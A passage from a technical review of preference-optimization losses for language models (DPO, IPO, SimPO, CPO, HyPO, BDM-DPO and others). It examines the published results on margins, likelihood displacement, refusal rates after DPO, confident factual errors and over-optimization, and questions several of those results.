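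If these are training pairs, the test measures how quickly each loss fits the labels. Mohri and Zhong attribute the cubic hinge's result to its larger gradients on pairs that fall short of the margin, which is consistent with this. DPO would probably fit nearly all the labels eventually, since its loss keeps falling until it does. A model that fits 99.7% of such noisy labels has memorized many wrong ones, so DPO could even rank new pairs better despite its lower accuracy on these.

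### A shift that depends on similarity

A uniform shift requires the same extra separation for two paraphrases as for a good answer and a bad one. Mohri and Zhong propose structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), which makes the shift proportional to the difference between the responses:

−log σ(z − τΔ(y_w, y_l))

Here τ is a scale factor, unrelated to IPO's τ, and Δ is a distance between the two responses. In the experiments, Δ was one minus the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. Other methods also vary the margin from pair to pair, but use different measures.

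The bound for this method applies to a weighted loss, which divides each pair's loss by that loss's value at z = 0. SA-DPO as defined leaves out the weights, so the bound doesn't directly cover it.

SA-DPO's shift is never negative and DPO has no such shift, so at any given z SA-DPO pushes the responses apart at least as hard as DPO does. Mohri and Zhong describe SA-DPO as relaxing the margin for similar responses, which is true compared with SimPO but not with DPO.

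Their own test on synonyms illustrates this. They made 100 pairs of responses that had the same meaning and differed by only a few characters. DPO ended with an average loss of about 0.17 and a scaled margin of about 1.70, and they describe DPO as stalled and as "hallucinating" a preference. SA-DPO ended with a loss of 0.003 and a scaled margin of about 6.32. If preferring one synonym to another is an error, SA-DPO made a larger error than DPO, because under Bradley–Terry its margin implies that 99.8% of people would prefer the chosen synonym, compared with 85% for DPO.

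The extra separation is also larger than SA-DPO's loss and margin can explain. They imply a shift of only about 0.5, so the two runs probably differed in some other way too.

The tests on held-out pairs are more informative. Mohri and Zhong trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written responses that GPT-4 rated, and split the test pairs at the median distance between responses. The hard subset contains the most similar 20%. They also trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on a smaller mixed dataset, DPO-Mix-7k. Average ranking accuracies over five runs were:

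| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct responses | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, similar responses | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, hard subset | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, distinct responses | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, similar responses | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO did best throughout, though its lead was small except on the hard subset. This is reasonable evidence that a margin shift can improve the ranking of new pairs. It is weaker evidence for adapting the shift, because SimPO differs from SA-DPO in other ways, such as having no reference model. DPO with a constant shift would have been a cleaner comparison, although the Qwen experiment did match the average size of the shift, at about 0.7. None of these tests included a loss with a finite target.

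The theory also doesn't easily explain the gain on the hard subset. Similar responses receive the smallest shifts, so SA-DPO should differ least from DPO on that subset, but it improved on DPO by 11 points. Training on the other pairs may have changed how the model ranks similar ones.

In a test of the quality of new responses, the Qwen models answered 200 held-out conversational prompts. PairRM, a small model trained to compare answers, ranked SA-DPO's answer above DPO's 58.5% of the time. With 200 prompts, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 65%. The result favours SA-DPO, but it comes from one automatic judge and doesn't compare SA-DPO with SimPO.

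### When the reference model favours the wrong response

The guarantees so far concern the implicit reward, which can rank a pair correctly while the raw log-probability still ranks it wrongly.

Chen and colleagues calculate how far the DPO loss must fall before the raw ranking of a pair becomes correct. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability c nats higher than the chosen one, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when the loss on that pair is at most

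−log σ(βc)

With β = 0.1 and an IPO target of 10 nats, this gives:

| Reference model's lead for the rejected response | DPO loss needed to correct the raw ranking | Agreement needed for DPO's optimum to correct it | Raw gap at zero IPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 0.47 | 62% | +5 nats |
| 15 nats | 0.20 | 82% | −5 nats |
| 30 nats | 0.049 | 95% | −20 nats |
| 60 nats | 0.0025 | 99.8% | −50 nats |

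In the 30-nat row, the DPO loss can fall by 90% from its starting value while the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability. DPO keeps widening the margin after that, but IPO reaches zero loss while the rejected response's log-probability is still 20 nats higher.

A finite target is therefore a disadvantage when the goal is correct raw rankings. Chen and colleagues suggest that IPO could use a larger target on pairs that the reference model ranks badly. Such a target would also override the strength of the preference. Correcting the 30-nat pair takes a margin of more than 30 nats, while DPO's optimum for a pair with 60% agreement is 4.1 nats.

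Chen and colleagues also estimated how well a model would rank pairs if it optimized the DPO or RLHF objective perfectly. They used a dataset in which four people had rated each pair, and tried five values of β between 0.01 and 10. For four widely used chat models, the median of this ideal accuracy by raw log-probability was 93% to 99%, while the models' actual accuracy was 40% to 42%.

The ideal accuracies are probably too high, though the actual accuracies are low either way. When all four raters agreed, the calculation treated the preference as about 99.9% certain, which at β = 0.1 means an optimal margin of 69 nats. But if 80% of people hold a preference, the optimal margin is 13.9 nats, and four raters will still all choose the majority's response 41% of the time. Azar and colleagues warn about the same mistake with single labels.

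Weakening the reference model's influence can raise raw ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained versions of Pythia 2.8B with the reference term in the DPO loss multiplied by factors from 0 to 2. But as in ordinary DPO training, once the weights had moved far enough, higher ranking accuracy came with a lower win rate. They suspect that widening the margins too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

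### DPO as a hinge with a negative target

Mohri and Zhong define a margin relative to the reference model for DPO, while Yang and colleagues look for one in the raw probabilities. With g again standing for the trained model's raw gap and g_ref for the reference model's, they show that as β grows without limit,

DPO loss / β → max(0, g_ref − g)

The limit is a hinge loss with a target of g_ref. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 30 nats, the target is −30. The loss is then zero at any raw gap above −30, even when the model still strongly favours the rejected response.

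The limit is a poor guide to DPO at ordinary settings. Training starts at g = g_ref, where this hinge becomes flat, so training on the limiting loss would not change the model. At β = 0.1, the corner of the hinge is so rounded that when the 30-nat pair reaches a raw tie, the slope is −0.047, about a tenth of its starting size, and training is still widening the gap.

Yang and colleagues argue that these weakening gradients can trap a model in an "undesirable solution space", where it has improved on the reference model but still ranks the rejected response higher. "Trap" is too strong, because the DPO loss on a single unanimous pair has no minimum at any finite point in that region. But a short training run may well end there, as the Pythia experiment of Chen and colleagues suggests.

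The proposed fix, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a reward for the raw gap to the RLHF objective. After an approximation, this becomes a margin shift in the DPO loss:

−log σ(z − γ · [1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)])

The shift is larger for pairs with low probability under the reference model. For a whole response with a log-probability of −70, 1/π_ref is about 2.5 × 10³⁰, and for a response 10 nats less likely it is about 22,000 times larger. No single γ can suit both, so a workable implementation has to rescale or cap the 1/π_ref terms.

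A variant called E-CPOC instead starts from the requirement that the raw gap be at least γ on every pair. When its smoothing is sharp, its loss simplifies to

−log σ(β · [g − max(g_ref, γ)])

On pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly by more than γ, this loss is the same as ordinary DPO. On all other pairs, it replaces the reference model's gap with γ, so the raw gap is shifted by the same amount for each of them. With β = 0.1 and γ = 1, the 30-nat pair starts with a slope of −0.96 instead of −0.50. The loss is still unbounded, so γ does not cap the margin.

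This correction can go wrong when the label is mistaken. If the reference model strongly favours the better response but the label marks the worse one as preferred, E-CPOC treats the pair as a serious error by the reference model and pushes hard in the wrong direction.

Length also makes some raw rankings hard to correct. At an average of −1 nat per token, a 500-token answer has a log-probability of −500 and a 20-token answer has one of −20, so ranking the long answer first would take a margin of 480 nats. But a person who prefers the long answer doesn't need the model to produce that exact text more often than the short one, because there are far more ways to write a good long answer. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones. For pairs like these, a wrong raw ranking may not be worth fixing.

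Yang and colleagues tested CPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct with two chat benchmarks that measure win rates. On Arena-Hard, CPO scored 32.6%, DPO 28.9% and SimPO 30.0%. The 90% intervals for CPO and DPO come close but don't overlap, while those for CPO and SimPO do. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected scores were 26.6% for CPO, 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. CPO therefore seems to improve somewhat on DPO, but we can't tell from win rates whether it did so by correcting raw rankings.

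## What happens to responses that the preference data does not contain?

Every loss covered so far depends on a preference pair only through its margin. If both responses become less likely by the same factor, the loss stays the same, no matter which other responses gain the lost probability.

### A third response

Song and colleagues show how far this can go with an example that has three responses and no prompt. Only y₁ and y₂ appear in the data. The reference model gives each of them a probability of one half and never produces y₃. Minimizing the IPO loss fixes the ratio of y₁ to y₂ and nothing else, so y₃ can take any probability short of 1. (The published proof gets the ratio wrong because it overlooks comparisons drawn in the reverse order, but the argument works for any fixed ratio.)

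Real language models give every response some probability, so suppose instead that the reference model produces y₃ once in a million samples. Everyone prefers y₁ to y₂, and the target margin is 5 nats. All three of these models then have an IPO loss of zero:

| y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 0.7% | almost 0 | 0.65 nats |
| 49.7% | 0.3% | 50% | 6.5 nats |
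| 1.0% | 0.007% | 99% | 13.6 nats |

The three models also have equal hinge losses and equal DPO losses, so a target margin alone does not control the KL divergence. It would if it applied to every pair, including those with y₃. Some response always has a log-ratio of zero or less, so if no margin exceeded 5 nats, no log-ratio could exceed 5 nats. The KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so it could not exceed 5 nats either.

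DPO has the same weakness even when its implicit reward is nearly right. Song and colleagues consider a model whose implicit reward is slightly too low on both y₁ and y₂. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 leaves about 10% of the probability for y₃, and an error of 0.1 leaves 63%.

DPO provably comes close to the best achievable objective if the data has global coverage, meaning that no possible model gives any response more than C times its reference probability. The shortfall is then at most proportional to C times the typical error of the implicit reward. This guarantee is almost useless for language because C is very large. For example, one possible model always writes the same paragraph, so it gives that paragraph probability 1. If the paragraph's reference log-probability is −70, C is at least 2.5 × 10³⁰.

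RLHF needs less coverage from the preference data because its reward model also scores y₃, and developers usually clip or normalize the scores. If all scores lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the RLHF solution from the reference model is at most 2R/β, so the data only has to cover models within that distance. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this gives a loose but finite limit of 20 nats. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample would also apply to RLHF if the reward model could give y₃ an infinite score.

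### Shared weights decide where the probability goes

The example proves that bad solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. If each response has its own logit and training uses plain gradient descent, each update raises the chosen response's logit, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, and leaves y₃'s logit unchanged. Under these assumptions, training from the reference model in the table to a 5-nat margin would make y₃ about six times less likely.

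Song and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind with 500 independent responses, half of them in the data, and found that DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half. Plain gradient descent from a uniform reference model can't do that, because its updates keep the average logit of the seen responses fixed, and spreading those logits apart can only increase the total probability of the seen responses. The optimizer or some other detail of the simulation must have caused the result.

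Because a language model uses the same parameters for all responses, training on one pair also changes the probability of unseen responses, which can help. In another example from Song and colleagues, each response has two features: y₁ is (1, 0), y₂ is (½, ½) and y₃ is (0, 1). The reward is a weighted sum of the features. The printed weights are 10 and 1, which make y₁ the best response, but the argument needs weights of 1 and 10, which give rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. A model that sees only comparisons of y₁ and y₂ can learn these weights and infer that y₃ is better than both. With a uniform reference model and β = 1, y₃ ends up with 98.9% of the probability. Both responses in the data become less likely, as they should, because y₃ has the highest reward.

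The same extrapolation does harm when the trend in the data doesn't continue beyond it. Suppose people prefer answers with some warnings to answers with none, and the data contains no answers that consist only of warnings. The reference model writes warnings-only answers 0.1% of the time and the other two kinds equally often. If the model represents the three kinds as equal steps along one feature, a 5-nat margin between no warnings and some warnings also puts warnings-only answers 5 nats ahead of answers with some warnings, and their share rises to 23%. With a 10-nat margin, their share is 98%. A finite target limits the damage here because all three kinds depend on the same feature, so limiting the margin between the two kinds in the data also limits how far the unseen kind can rise.

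### Likelihood displacement

In the first section's worked pair, the margin grew even though the chosen response became less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

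Earlier work had blamed limited model capacity, large datasets or long responses. Razin and colleagues removed all three explanations by training on one prompt with one-token responses. The prompt asked whether the model would agree with a statement. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two training steps, averaged over runs:

| Model | Chosen, rejected | DPO | IPO |
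|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo 1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.88 → 0.01 |
| Gemma 2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.62 → 0.59 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.99 → 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.91 → 0.66 |

IPO looks milder in most rows, but this is weak evidence about the effect of its target. Razin and colleagues trained IPO at a tenth of DPO's learning rate because higher rates made it unstable, and they set its target at 50 nats, which is a very large margin for a single token.

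Much of the lost probability went to harmless variants, such as "yes" in lower case. But when OLMo was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by about 40 percentage points in the first five steps. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to "no" with a space in front, so the reversal of meaning was temporary in this case.

The model computes each token's logit as the inner product of a hidden vector, which summarizes the text so far, and a vector stored for that token. Training on a preference pair moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. This raises the logit of every token whose vector has a positive inner product with that difference, regardless of the token's meaning.

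As a crude example, suppose each token's vector is a single number for how negative the word is: 3 for "Never", 2 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is 2 − 3 = −1, so training lowers the hidden state, which is also a single number here. For each unit it falls, the logit of "Never" drops by 3, the logit of "No" drops by 2 and the logit of "Yes" rises by 2. "No" gains 1 on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains 4 on "No". In a real model, training also adjusts the token vectors, which raises the chosen token directly. Razin and colleagues prove that if only the token vectors change, the chosen token never loses probability.

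For longer responses, their analysis leads to a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let S_w be the sum of the hidden vectors at each token of the chosen response, and S_l the same sum for the rejected one. Then

CHES = S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖²

A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. Razin and colleagues tested this by training three models separately on sets of 512 pairs at five levels of the score. In all three models, the chosen responses lost more probability when the score was higher. On the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen responses gained probability. The edit distance between the two responses, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement. The ranking by CHES also held under IPO. Nearly all hidden vectors in these models have positive inner products with each other, so a long rejected response raises the raw score,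 which therefore partly measures length.

### Training to refuse, and refusing less

In the most worrying result, training models to refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, sampled two responses to each from the model itself, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and the researchers used a small reward model to choose the preferred one. Although no pair ranked compliance above refusal, one epoch of DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. The drops on test prompts were similar.

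The learning rate was the highest of those tried at which the loss still fell, so a lower one might have done less harm. Still, the results are consistent with the mechanism. Training on human-labelled pairs, each with one refusal and one harmful answer, raised the probability of the chosen responses and did not reduce refusals.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores also prevented the drop, and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised loss did. But the filtered set had only about 18 pairs. If that run also lasted one epoch, it made a single update, compared with about a dozen on the full data, so part of the benefit may come from training less.

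### How much a finite target helps

Razin and colleagues analyze DPO, IPO and SLiC together. In their formula for how fast the chosen response's log-probability changes, the choice of loss affects only an overall multiplier, the size of the loss's slope. For a single pair and very small steps, all these losses therefore move the weights along the same path at different speeds. When the margin reaches 5 nats, the chosen response has lost the same amount of probability under each loss. IPO and SLiC's hinge loss then stop at their targets, while DPO continues along the path. With many pairs, the losses follow different paths because each weights the pairs differently.

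Stopping at a target margin helps only if the target is small enough. In the "Never" example, training to a 5-nat margin raises the log-probability of "Yes" relative to "No" by 20 nats. If "Yes" began a million times less likely than "No", it would overtake "No" at a margin of about 3.5 nats, which is below the usual targets.

A target also changes what happens as the rejected response becomes very unlikely. Training acts on logits, not directly on probabilities, and the loss pushes the rejected response's logit down with strength β|f′(z)|. Suppose β = 0.1, both responses start with probability one half, and the chosen one stays there. Under DPO, this push falls from 0.027 at a margin of 10 nats to 0.0007 at 50 nats. The derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability is β|f′(z)| / π(y_l|x), which rises from about 1,200 to about 7 × 10¹⁸ over the same range because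 the probability shrinks faster than the push. DPO therefore pushes the rejected response down ever more slowly, but with no lower limit on its probability.

With a 10-nat target, IPO and the hinge loss stop pushing once the rejected response has fallen to about 0.002%. This floor is relative to the chosen response, so if the chosen response's log-probability falls by 20 nats, the rejected one's can fall by 30 with the loss still at its minimum. IPO also corrects margins that overshoot the target, but this does not always restore lost probability, because it can narrow the margin by making the chosen response even less likely.

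### Remedies that act on more than the difference

The simplest remedy is to add a weighted supervised loss, −log π(y_w|x). In the three-response example, the models with zero IPO loss differ in this supervised loss, which is lowest for the model that assigns almost no probability to y₃. The weight has to be tuned separately for each preference loss. Razin and colleagues settled on weights of 0.1 and 1 for their two models under DPO but 1,000 under IPO, whose unscaled squared loss has far larger gradients.

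*Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) instead anchors each response separately. Write a for the log-ratio of trained to reference probability of the chosen response, and b for that of the rejected one. Cal-DPO adds to a logistic loss the terms

(a − 1/(2β))² + (b + 1/(2β))² = ½(a − b − 1/β)² + ½(a + b)²

The first part of the rearrangement on the right is an IPO loss with a target of 1/β. The second part is new and penalizes any joint rise or fall in a and b, which a pairwise loss does not constrain. For the worked pair, where a = −2 and b = −12, the second part would be 98.

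However, the anchors can be wrong. At β = 0.1 they require the chosen response to gain 5 nats, which is impossible for a short answer that the reference model already gives half the time. They also push up the probability of the chosen response, as a supervised loss does. This is wrong when both responses in a pair are mediocre, because the KL-regularized optimum then lowers the probability of both, as in the example where the best response was missing from the data.

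χPO, from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), changes the link between reward and probability. Let ρ be the ratio of a response's trained probability to its reference probability. DPO's implicit reward is β log ρ, while χPO uses β(ρ + log ρ). The added ρ makes large increases in probability expensive. With β = 0.1, if no two responses differ by more than 1 in implicit reward, DPO's formula still allows a response to become 22,000 times more likely than under the reference model. Under χPO's formula the limit is about nine times.

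This allows a stronger guarantee, which only requires the data to cover the good model one wants to compete with, not every possible model. But in the three-response example, the χPO loss also depends only on y₁ and y₂, so it can't exclude a large y₃ by itself. The guarantee excludes that case by assuming that implicit rewards are bounded on all responses, including those missing from the data.

Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which acts on the KL divergence directly. It adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty estimated on responses sampled from the model during training. These samples need no labels. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the results were:

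| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 nats |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 nats |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 nats |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 nats |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so 69 nats is at least 1.3 nats per token, which is a very large change. HyPO also did better than DPO on chat benchmarks with Llama 3 8B Instruct, scoring 30.7% against 28.4% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. That comparison is less controlled, because HyPO also penalized length and took 18 hours to train instead of three. HyPO's summaries still won less often than those from RLHF. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better than an implicit one.

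### Ranking responses from new distributions

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compare DPO's implicit reward with a separate reward model. The two fit the training data about equally well, but in five settings where the test data came from a different distribution, the implicit reward's ranking accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower in the worst case.

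An average of this kind can hide large differences between cases. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, described in the first section, the implicit reward failed almost completely on paraphrased replies but worked well on new subjects. A finite target could make the wrong scores on paraphrases smaller, but it is unlikely to correct them, because each of these losses changes the token probabilities in the same direction for a given pair.

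### Unbounded margins and confident factual errors

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) connects margins to a different kind of unseen response, the answer to a factual question that was not in the preference data. The researchers asked ten models 22,267 trivia questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. Five base models made 38 to 104 such errors each. Their instruction-tuned versions made 560 to 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

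The chat format of the prompts seems to account for about half or more of this increase, although Huang and colleagues attribute most of it to the trained weights. When they removed the chat format as a control, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B kept about half of its excess over the base model, Qwen3 8B kept a third and Llama 3 8B kept 15%. The weights still matter, since even without the chat format the instruction-tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

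Preference training is only one contributor. The open Tülu 3 models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, have public checkpoints for each stage of training:

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 852 | 13% |

Confident correct answers also increased at every stage, so the error rate among confident answers rose much less than the number of confident errors. The final stage also added errors, even though it uses no pairwise loss.

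The proposed remedy, BDM-DPO (Bounded Dynamic Margin DPO), puts a ceiling on the scaled margin:

−log σ(min(z, M)), with M = M₀ · exp(−γH / log|V|)

Here H is the entropy of the reference model's first token, |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and γ is a constant that sets how strongly uncertainty lowers the ceiling. This is a saturating loss, the same as DPO below M and flat above it. M₀ is 3.8 in the paper's main text and 3.0 in parts of its appendix. At β = 0.1, these are margins of 38 and 30 nats, far above common targets for IPO. At z = 3.8, DPO's slope is only 4% of its initial size, so the ceiling removes only the small gradient beyond that point.

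That push adds up over many epochs. Huang and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, which started with 1,615 confident errors and 47.8% accuracy, for ten epochs on 3,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback:

| Epoch | DPO: accuracy | DPO: confident errors | BDM-DPO: accuracy | BDM-DPO: confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 47.5% | 1,612 |
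| 5 | 45.8% | 2,045 | 47.5% | 1,610 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 47.6% | 1,559 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 47.6% | 1,480 |

At epoch 8, the ceiling prevented 35% of DPO's confident errors. The counts call for some caution, because another table in the paper lists about 2,050 errors for DPO after epoch 3 and 2,230 after epoch 5. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew even with the ceiling, from 0.279 to 0.363 under BDM-DPO, compared with 0.282 to 0.410 under DPO.

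Other controls suggest that the details of the ceiling matter little. In a one-epoch pilot on 2,000 questions, DPO made 153 confident errors, compared with 142 for a fixed ceiling and 138 to 143 for ceilings that depended on entropy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 in DPO worked about as well as the ceiling after one epoch (1,595 errors with the higher β and 1,593 with the ceiling). On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the ceiling reduced the count from 1,718 to 1,627. On Qwen3 8B, where DPO did not cause runaway confidence, the ceiling had no benefit. The study did not compare BDM-DPO with IPO or a hinge loss, so it supports limiting the margin but does not show that BDM-DPO is a better way to do so.

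The accompanying theorem adds little. It states that DPO drives the margin toward infinity on a preference pair about a fact the reference model hasn't learned. The logistic loss does this for any pair with a single label, whether or not the model has learned the fact. According to the theorem, the gap between the model's two most likely first tokens must then also go to infinity, which would put all the probability on one answer.

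That step doesn't follow. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over 100 names, and training drives the rejected name's probability to zero while the other 99 keep equal shares. The margin is infinite, yet the model is almost as uncertain as before. As with y₃, the pairwise loss doesn't determine what happens to the other responses. The theorem also doesn't explain why the confident answers should be wrong, or why training on UltraFeedback should affect trivia questions that aren't in it. Any such effect must come through the shared weights, which the proof doesn't model.

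The evidence for limiting the margin comes from the ten-epoch experiment. A shorter DPO run would also have avoided most of the harm. After one epoch, DPO had added only 15 confident errors to the starting model's 1,615 and had lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

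## Which losses hold up when training goes on for long?

In the ten-epoch experiment above, DPO lost accuracy on trivia questions, while a loss with a ceiling on the margin did not. Testing whether a finite target also protects the quality of a model's writing requires training models with several losses under the same conditions and scoring samples during training. Three studies did this on TL;DR, where the model summarizes Reddit posts and the preference data consists of about 92,000 comparisons of summaries.

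The results of three studies seem to conflict. Tang and colleagues (2024) found that all the losses reached about the same quality. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found IPO more stable than DPO and SLiC. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, found that DPO collapsed while IPO remained stable. None of the studies compared the losses on models with more than 6.9 billion parameters, so this is early evidence from small models.

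### Two terms near the starting point

Every pair starts at h = 0, so the first part of training depends on the shape of the loss near zero. Tang and colleagues approximate the average loss there with a Taylor expansion:

average of f(βh) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · β · average of h + ½ f″(0) · β² · average of h²

The term with h rewards separation and the term with h² penalizes departures from the reference model, as in the IPO loss. Completing the square turns the sum into an IPO loss, (β′h − 1)², where β′ = β · |f″(0) / f′(0)|.

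| Loss | f′(0) | f″(0) | β′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (IPO) | −2 | 2 | β |
| Truncated quadratic | −2 | 2 | β |
| Exponential | −1 | 1 | β |
| Logistic (DPO) | −0.5 | 0.25 | β/2 |
| Savage | −0.25 | 0.125 | β/2 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO at β = 0.1 therefore starts out like IPO at β = 0.05, which has a target of 20 nats. The two diverge as the margin grows, and at 20 nats DPO's slope is still about a quarter of its initial value. The hinge loss is a straight line near zero, so it has no penalty until a pair reaches its target.

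### A penalty on the data and a penalty on the model

The h² term is similar to the KL penalty in RLHF, but it averages over responses in the dataset, while the KL divergence averages over responses that the trained model generates. Tang and colleagues show that if both responses in each pair came from the current model, the gradient of the average h² would be proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence. With a fixed dataset, this holds only while the model's responses still resemble the data.

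The paper illustrates the difference with a one-dimensional example. The reference distribution has three bumps, the data come from a different three-bump distribution, and training can only shift the reference distribution sideways. Both penalties are zero when the shift is zero. The data penalty also has local minima at shifts far from zero, so gradient descent on it could get stuck there without reducing the KL divergence.

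Tang and colleagues then tracked both penalties while training a summarization model with the IPO loss. When β was large, the two rose together. When β was small, the data penalty grew quickly and was a poor indicator of the KL divergence. In the range where they moved together, the average of ½h² ran from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30 nats. Both quantities therefore span a factor of about 100, although Tang and colleagues describe the KL divergence as varying far more.

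The difference in level is more informative. If the data came from the model itself, the KL divergence would be about half the average of ½h² for small changes. Here it was about ten times as large, so the model seems to have moved much further on its own responses than on those in the dataset.

### Twenty thousand steps with six losses

For the main experiment, Tang and colleagues needed a measure of true quality. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model to judge pairs of summaries, relabelled the whole dataset with it, and treated its verdicts as the truth. This rules out a mismatch between the labels and the evaluation. They then trained a much smaller T5 model with each of the six losses in the table. (The paper gives its size as 110 million parameters in one place and 700 million in another.)

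Each run lasted 20,000 steps of 32 pairs, or about seven passes through the data. Tang and colleagues tried β values as low as 0.01 and as high as 100, and used two learning rates. Every 2,000 steps, the judge compared the model's summaries with those of a strong fixed opponent.

Under every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. This is over-optimization, a fall in true quality as training moves the model further from the reference model. When Tang and colleagues pooled all the checkpoints and plotted win rate against KL divergence, the curves for the six losses overlapped and peaked at similar win rates and KL divergences.

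The squared loss and the truncated quadratic did best at β near 1, and the other four losses mostly at β near 10, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1 as the best value for the logistic loss. At large β, KL divergence was lowest with the squared loss and the truncated quadratic, higher with the hinge, and highest with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses. At small β, the losses hardly differed.

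The exponential loss is a useful check on the Taylor expansion because it has the same β′ as the squared loss. The expansion therefore predicts the same amount of regularization for both, but in the experiment the exponential loss behaved like the logistic loss. Its difference from the squared loss must come from larger margins, where increasing the margin further still lowers the exponential loss but not the squared loss.

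This experiment could easily have missed small differences in quality, because each win rate came from only 256 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of about six points either way. The prompts also came from the training set. For each β, Tang and colleagues summarized a loss by the 90th percentile of its checkpoints, which is a reasonable estimate of the best the loss can do but doesn't show how quickly the model deteriorates afterwards.

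A further experiment used the original human labels for training and PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model, to judge 2,000 summaries. Here nearly every loss did best at a β between 0.1 and 1, and the losses performed about equally when compared directly at β = 0.1. The tenfold difference in the best β therefore can't be used as a general rule for converting β between losses.

### Deterioration within a single epoch

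Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β. Training lasted one epoch, about 720 steps of 128 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts, at four points during training and at the end.

Win rates followed hump-shaped curves with all three losses, DPO, SLiC and IPO. Runs with a small β, which allows a large KL divergence, often did best after a quarter of the epoch and then got worse while the KL divergence kept rising. The 1B model moved furthest from its reference model and got worse almost immediately. DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO generally ended with a lower KL divergence at the same β, and at 6.9B its win rate declined little or not at all.

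Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula that earlier work had used for RLHF with a separate reward model:

R(d) = d · (a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The constants a and b depend on the model, and the curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. This formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well as the formula. The fit is therefore good evidence that the curve rises and then falls, but not that it follows this particular formula.

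The early decline is probably not due to memorized labels. Azar and colleagues' argument for IPO concerns models that fit each single label as if it were unanimous, but in the first quarter of an epoch the model hasn't seen any pair twice. More likely, training strengthens a tendency shared across pairs, such as a preference for longer summaries, beyond the point where it helps.

It's also hard to tell when win rate has peaked, and so when to stop DPO, without sampling from the model and judging the samples. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's ranking accuracy was clearly related to win rate. A fall in the probability of the chosen responses wasn't a warning sign either, because win rates at first improved as it fell.

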